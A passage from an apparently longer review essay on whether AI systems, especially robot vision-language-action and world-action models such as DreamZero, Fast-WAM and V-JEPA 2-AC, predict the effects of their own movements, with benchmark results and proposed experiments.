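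### Telling one's own effects from other changes

Disowning a word is a small case of a more general skill, distinguishing self-generated from world-generated outcomes. In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) list this skill as one of five functions through which brains model the world, along with others such as navigation and control of the body's internal state. They argue that animals acquire such models by acting, while current AI systems mostly learn from data that somebody else selected.

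The zoom experiments, like the casino experiment with Claude 1.3 and the backward inference in Sokoban, are relevant to this question but don't answer it. A wrong crop is outside interference, but nobody asked the models whether they or something else had caused it.

Rotation would make a simple test. Zheng and colleagues gave DeepEyes a rotation tool just by describing it in the prompt, with no further training, and its accuracy on randomly turned images of text rose from 80.1% to 83.6%. An experimenter could let such a model ask for a quarter turn and sometimes turn the picture a further quarter:

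outside change = observed turn − turn the model asked for = 180° − 90° = 90°

In other trials the model would ask for a half turn and get exactly that. It would see the same upside-down picture, but there would be no outside change. A model that judges only by the picture must give the same answer in both cases.

Language models have an advantage over the brain here because the command stays in the context, where they can read it again. But the studies of random crops suggest that a model can have both its request and the result in its context and still not compare them.

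### Does perception need a body?

Some philosophers and psychologists would say that none of this is perception. They hold the enactive view, on which perceiving means having mastered how one's bodily movements change one's sensations. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) encourages AI researchers to adopt this view. Someone who turns their eyes to the left knows, in practice, that things will shift to the right. Turning the head changes the timing and loudness of a sound at each ear, which reveals where the sound comes from. A fingertip feels a fine texture through vibrations that depend on how fast it moves. These relations are called sensorimotor contingencies. If perceiving means mastering them, a system without a body cannot perceive.

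The argument is about more than having sensors that move. Rafiee and Sutton borrow the example of a system that has watched many traffic lights and correctly predicts their changes. If a light breaks, the system can't stop the traffic or find the fault, because it has learned what usually comes next but not how to change it. They add that a living thing has to keep itself alive, so some of what it perceives matters to it, whereas an AI system's goals are chosen by someone else.

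The structure of a body can also simplify perception. Hoffmann and Patni (2025) give the example of the housefly in *Embodied AI in Machine Learning*. As a fly moves forward, objects at its side sweep past faster than those ahead. The facets of its eye are packed more densely towards the front, which compensates for the difference, so the same simple circuit can detect motion across the whole eye. A model that receives standard camera images can't benefit from an arrangement like this.

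The functional reply is that what matters is how input depends on output, whatever produces the output. Butlin and colleagues took this position when they accepted a virtual avatar. A zoom tool also has contingencies. Halving the width of the box doubles the apparent size of what is inside, and moving the box left shifts everything in it right, much as with the eye. A model that had learned these relations and used them to interpret each crop would have mastered a small set of contingencies without a body. Rafiee and Sutton themselves say that several formal frameworks, including world models, capture part of the link between action and perception, though they deny that this makes the two views equivalent.

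Critics of passive learning often cite a 1963 experiment that can support either side. As Hoffmann and Patni recount, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in darkness except for sessions in a small arena. In each pair, one kitten walked around, and its movements pulled a trolley that carried the other. Both had similar visual experience. Later, only the kittens that had walked placed their paws correctly by sight, avoided an apparent drop and blinked at approaching objects. Both kittens had bodies, so having a body wasn't enough. Only one controlled what it saw, which should matter according to the functional reply. But it did so by walking, so the experiment doesn't show that anything could learn the same from control without a body.

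The functional reply is sufficient for the question of whether a model uses predictions of its own effects, because the four tests don't mention a body. The enactive objection still reveals a weakness in the evidence from images. A crop always shows the same pixels at a larger size, the picture doesn't change while the model thinks, and a badly chosen view does little harm. A model can manage in such a setting without learning much about how its actions change what it sees, as DeepEyes apparently did.

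## Robots that predict the effect of their movements

A badly chosen image crop does little harm, but a robot that closes its gripper too early may knock over the cup it was reaching for. Robots should therefore benefit more from knowing what their movements will do. Many robots now contain a language model, but a separate component often makes the predictions.

### From choosing steps to producing movements

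In SayCan (2022), a Google system, the language model had no control over the motors. The robot had a fixed set of skills, such as picking up a sponge, and carried out the one with the highest

score = P(skill is a useful next step | instruction) × P(skill succeeds | current situation)

The language model supplied the first probability. A separate network supplied the second, and only that network had learned about outcomes, from robots' attempts. Suppose someone has spilled a drink, and the language model gives 0.6 to picking up a sponge and 0.3 to going to the kitchen. If no sponge is in reach, the chances of success might be 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying the probabilities gives scores of 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot goes to the kitchen.

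Inner Monologue, later the same year, also told the language model what had happened by adding it to the prompt, for example that the robot had failed to pick up the sponge. The model could then try again or change its plan without having predicted anything.

A vision-language-action model produces the movements itself. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. A vision-language model turns the camera image and the instruction into internal activations, and a second network, the action expert, uses these to produce a short run of movements. In a two-armed setup in *R²-WAM* (2026), a run has 32 steps, and each step sets targets for 12 joints and two grippers.

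The action expert starts with random numbers and turns them into movements over several small steps, a method called flow matching. To train it, developers mix noise into a movement that a person demonstrated:

- mixture = (1 − t) × demonstrated movement + t × noise
- target = noise − demonstrated movement

Here t is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose the person moved the gripper 4 cm to the right, the noise is −2 and t is 0.5. The mixture is then 1 and the target is −6. A network that receives the mixture and correctly outputs −6 has identified the movement, because the mixture minus t times the output is 1 − 0.5 × (−6) = 4.

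The training target contains only the demonstrated movement, so training does not require the model to predict what the movement will do. The model could learn to close the gripper whenever a cup is between the fingers without predicting that the cup will then rise with the arm. Yang (2026) notes in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* that agents trained only by imitation often do badly on tasks unlike their demonstrations.

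Probes of OpenVLA suggested that such a model may still learn more than its training requires. The concept paper *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) proposes to test how well a robot model's encoding of an image can predict the effects of actions.

### Predicting images and movements together

WorldVLA (2025) trains one network to act and to predict. According to *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), it starts from Chameleon, a model that both interprets and generates images. In some training examples, the network produces movements from an instruction and recent images. In others, it produces the next image from an image and a movement. The same weights therefore serve as both the policy and the world model in the formula near the start. *Large VLM-based Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey, says that each task improves the other. The predicted images have to depend on the movement,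 so researchers could run the first test on WorldVLA directly.

The best-known systems of 2026 start from a video generator instead. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), another survey, calls them world-action models and defines them by their training, which covers future observations as well as actions. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, introduced one of the strongest, NVIDIA's DreamZero. Leaving out the robot's own joint positions, it learns

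P(future video, movements | past video, instruction) = P(future video | past video, instruction) × P(movements | past and future video)

The first factor doesn't include the movements. Like the predictor trained on terminal logs, it forecasts what the scene will look like if the robot does its job. *R²-WAM* notes that the published results of Fast-WAM, a similar model, also come from video prediction that ignores the action. Such a predictor isn't a world model in the sense used here, and the first test can't be run on it because it has no action input to change.

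The second factor is what Zhu calls inverse dynamics, working out which action belongs to an observed change. This does require some knowledge of what actions do, as Bayes' rule shows:

P(action | before, after) ∝ P(after | before, action) × P(action | before)

Suppose the demonstrators push a cup left and right equally often, and it moves left after 90% of left pushes and 10% of right pushes. If the cup moved left, the probability that it was pushed left is 90%, compared with 50% if pushes had no effect. But if the demonstrators nearly always pushed left, the model could usually identify the correct action without having learned what a push does. The future video also shows the robot's arm, so the model can probably infer much of the movement from the arm without using the cup.

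### What DreamZero can do

Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter model, on about 500 hours of robot work done by remote control in 22 places, including homes, restaurants and supermarkets. It predicts 1.6 seconds of video and movement at a time and can update its plan about seven times a second. The text encoder that processes the instruction stayed fixed during this training.

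On familiar tasks with new objects in new places, DreamZero completed 62.2% of the work on average, compared with 27.4% for the best vision-language-action model. On ten tasks absent from its training, such as untying shoelaces, it completed 39.5%, compared with 16.3%. These figures include partial credit for unfinished tasks. On another robot, DreamZero fully completed only 22.5% of its attempts at unfamiliar tasks, while the two competing models completed 12.5% and 7.5%.

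These comparisons don't isolate the effect of prediction, because DreamZero started from a model that had learned from a vast amount of video, while the other models started from models of images and text. Size doesn't explain the difference, since in a smaller experiment on easy tasks, DreamZero made 50% progress and a vision-language-action model of the same size made none.

Other results suggest that the predicted video guides the movements. Ye and colleagues report that most failures began with a mistake in the predicted video, which the robot then carried out. They also trained DreamZero on 12 minutes of video of people doing nine of the unfamiliar tasks. This video contained no robot movements to imitate, yet the robot's progress on those tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. The standard errors were 7.6 and 10.4 points, so some of the gain could be due to chance. A direct test would be to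 replace the predicted video with one in which the robot picks up a different object, and see which object the real arm reaches for.

### Taking the prediction away

Video prediction might help by teaching the network useful things during training, or by giving it a picture of the future to use before each movement. To separate these two effects, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, trained four versions of a model with 6 billion parameters. They tested them in two simulators, RoboTwin, which has two-armed tasks, and LIBERO, which has household tasks for a single arm.

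| Version | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on video prediction, acts without predicting | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Predicts video and movements together | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Predicts video first, then movements | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| Never trains on video prediction | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Training on prediction helped, but predicting before acting made almost no difference on average. When a real robot had to fold a towel, the version without prediction training succeeded 10% of the time, far below the other three versions. Predicting first took 810 milliseconds per run of movements, compared with 190 for acting directly.

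All four versions started from the same video generator, so even the one with no further prediction training had learned to predict video before it saw a robot. The results also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. When the robot had to put a can in a basket in randomly varied scenes, the version that predicted video first succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 72% for the version with no further prediction training.

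In *iWAM*, Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion by testing in unfamiliar places. They trained two models from the same video generator on DROID, a large and varied collection of real robot recordings. Both models learned to predict video, but only one generated a prediction before acting. Each model then tried three new tasks on a real robot, 20 times per task.

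| Task | Acts without predicting | Predicts video first |
|---|---|---|
| Put three blocks in a bowl | 0% | 85% |
| Move a pen from a cup to the table | 30% | 85% |
| Fold a towel | 10% | 70% |
| Average | 13.3% | 80.0% |

The model that didn't predict placed at least one block in 80% of its attempts, but never all three. It sometimes handled objects unrelated to the instruction, or gave up on the right object after a missed grasp.

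The two studies are compatible if predicting the future helps mainly in new situations. Kapoor and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation. With the two parts of the model trained separately, predicting first improved success by a relative 0.9% in familiar settings and 6.0% in altered ones. They also built a version that gives the action network a rough internal indication of one possible future without generating the pictures. In simulation, it succeeded almost as often as the full version, with about a sixth of the delay. The benefit therefore seems to come more from settling on one particular future than from generating it in detail.

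This is strong evidence that a generated future can improve a robot's choices, but that future is more like a plan than a prediction of what a given movement would do.

How much video prediction helps depends on the test. *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (2026) reports that a robot packing soft parts succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts when it had trained on video prediction alongside actions, and in 13 of 20 when it hadn't. If the training made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. In *X-World* (2026), removing video prediction from the last stage of training lowered success on LIBERO only from 98.5% to 98.3%. LIBERO leaves almost no room for improvement, and an earlier stage had already adapted the model to video. Without that earlier stage, success fell to 89.5%.

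### Adding prediction to a vision-language model

The world-action models above mainly provide evidence about video generators. Ma and colleagues' study is more relevant to language models, because their robot's main network was Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model with no earlier robot training. They added prediction in four ways. One trained the vision-language model's own activations to match an encoding of future images. The other three gave the action expert access to a prediction from extra tokens, a second network running alongside, or a separate predictor.

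All four raised the average success rate on four real tasks, from 45.0% to between 56.3% and 73.8%. In RoboTwin, success rose by 5.5 to 8.6 points on short tasks and by 16.5 to 26.3 points on long ones. In control experiments, adding the extra network without training it to predict brought a smaller gain.

But prediction could also interfere with existing skills, as it sometimes did in text environments. π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence, had already trained on a lot of robot data. When Ma and colleagues trained its activations to match future images, its average success in RoboTwin fell from 69.1% to 63.6%. Using a separate predictor changed those activations less and raised average success to 71.7%.

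*PLaW-VLA* (2026) separates the benefit of learning to predict from the benefit of using the predictions when acting. Without prediction training, its model succeeded on 67.6% of the altered tasks in LIBERO-Plus, a harder version of LIBERO. With prediction training, it succeeded on 69.8% if it couldn't use the predicted future when acting, and on 72.7% if it could. Learning to predict and using the predictions therefore contributed about equally.

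We still can't conclude that these models can predict what different movements would do. In Ma and colleagues' designs, the predictor receives the image and the instruction but not the proposed movement. Their robots may do better because they predict the next scene correctly, or because learning to predict improved their perception of the present scene. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) found more future-related features in world-action models than in vision-language-action models, but it describes this evidence as associative rather than causal.

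### Planning without a language model

Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC (2025) predicts the result of each proposed movement. It starts from a video encoder trained on internet video, and according to Ye and colleagues, it needed only 62 hours of robot data to learn how actions change the scene. It predicts an internal description of the next image instead of its pixels, so it can ignore unpredictable details.

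The system receives a picture of the goal, such as a cup on a plate. Like the screen agents described earlier, it simulates its options before acting. It picks the sequence of movements whose predicted result is closest to the picture, carries out the first movement, then looks again and repeats the search. The system as a whole meets the first three tests because its predictor learned from recorded actions and their outcomes, and its choices depend on the predictions by design.

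This success shows that a system can learn a usable world model from video and a modest amount of robot experience, without descriptions in words. It can't show that language models have learned anything similar, because no language model chooses the actions. But a robot with a language model could use a separate world model to predict the effects of its actions. In *World Action Planner* (2026), a vision-language model proposes actions and a world model simulates them before the robot moves. The robot does better than when the same vision-language model acts directly, and the paper attributes the improvement to simulating and searching among actions.

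### Learning from the robot's own failures

Most of these robots learned from people's demonstrations. Physical Intelligence's π*0.6 (2025) also learns from its own attempts, including failed ones. A second network, trained on those attempts, estimates from the scene how much longer the robot will need to finish the task. Both networks start from vision-language models.

Suppose the second network estimates that 30 seconds remain. One second later, after a good grasp, it estimates 25. The movement has then saved

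30 − 25 − 1 = 4 seconds

If the robot instead drops the object and the estimate rises to 40, the movement has added 11 seconds. The robot model trains on both movements, each labeled as better or worse than expected. When the robot later works on its own, the software requests movements that are better than expected. Physical Intelligence reported that the robot completed some of its hardest tasks more than twice as fast after this training.

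The robot learns from its actions and their outcomes, but it mainly learns the value of its actions. The second network predicts one consequence, the time to success, but not what the scene will look like. If the robot has learned to assemble boxes and the owner now wants them left flat, its estimates don't indicate which movements would leave a box flat. In Balleine's terms, the robot might fail an outcome devaluation test. Its original training in following instructions could help it pass, but passing that way wouldn't show what it had learned from its failures.

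*Direct Experience World-Model Optimization* (2026) trains Fast-WAM to predict the video of failed attempts but not to imitate the movements that led to them. Compared with training on successful actions alone, adding video of successes and failures reduced the error in predicted video by 32.7% on a plant-watering task and by 17.8% on folding glasses. The robots also succeeded more often. This method teaches the model what failure looks like, but if its video predictions ignore the movement, as in Fast-WAM's published results, the model can learn that a situation often ends badly without learning which movement caused the failure.

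### Moving the cup, the camera and the arm

Engineers can run a physical version of contingency degradation by moving the objects or the camera around a robot. If a cup is moved 10 cm further away, a reach that used to grasp it now misses. If the camera moves to the other side of the table, a gripper that moves left appears to move right. Dimming the lights is a useful comparison because it changes the picture but not what any movement does.

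LIBERO-Plus includes all of these changes. The table gives success rates from Ma and colleagues' study for the model without prediction and the four versions with it.

| What changed | Without prediction | With prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 48.2% | 54.4% to 59.7% |
| Robot's starting position | 51.4% | 46.8% to 53.5% |
| Layout of objects | 71.3% | 69.5% to 75.9% |
| Noise in the image | 65.3% | 69.5% to 74.2% |
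| Lighting | 96.0% | 94.6% to 97.6% |
| Background | 92.9% | 93.5% to 96.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 91.4% | 88.5% to 91.6% |

Training the models to predict seems to have improved their vision more than their knowledge of the arm. If it had taught them what their movements do, it should have helped most when those effects changed. It helped when the camera moved, but it helped nearly as much with noisy images, where the effects stayed the same. When the arm started in a different position, three of the four versions with prediction did slightly worse than the model without it.

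Kapoor and colleagues' simulated tests support the same conclusion. The model that predicted video before acting and the model that acted directly both succeeded about 98% of the time in the original layout. When objects started in new positions, the first succeeded 10.9% of the time and the second 10.5%, so both had probably learned where to reach in the original scenes.

A robot can also cope with these changes without any training on future images. *Faster-WAM* (2026) lists results for two ordinary vision-language-action models, π0 and its successor π0.5. After the camera moved, π0 succeeded 13.8% of the time and π0.5 75.4%. After the arm's starting position changed, π0 succeeded 6.0% of the time and π0.5 77.5%. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model predicts the effects of its movements. *OpenWAM* (2026) finds that vision-language-action models handle unfamiliar conditions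 better than world-action models, the opposite of what DreamZero's results suggest. The paper adds that enough varied training data can make up for the weakness of either kind of model.

None of the seven changes alters the physics. An experimenter could make the cup heavier, or have the software halve every movement the model commands. If the model commands a 10 cm movement and the arm moves only 5 cm, a model that tracks its own effects should soon start commanding 20 cm to move the arm 10 cm. A model that receives only the current image can keep moving the arm until it reaches the target, but it can't learn the new rule because it has no record of its earlier commands.

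DreamZero would have trouble with this test too. Its memory holds up to 6.6 seconds of video but not the movements it requested. After each run of movements, it also replaces the predicted frames in its memory with real ones. This stops errors from building up, but it discards the predictions the model would need to detect that its arm had moved only half as far as it should have.
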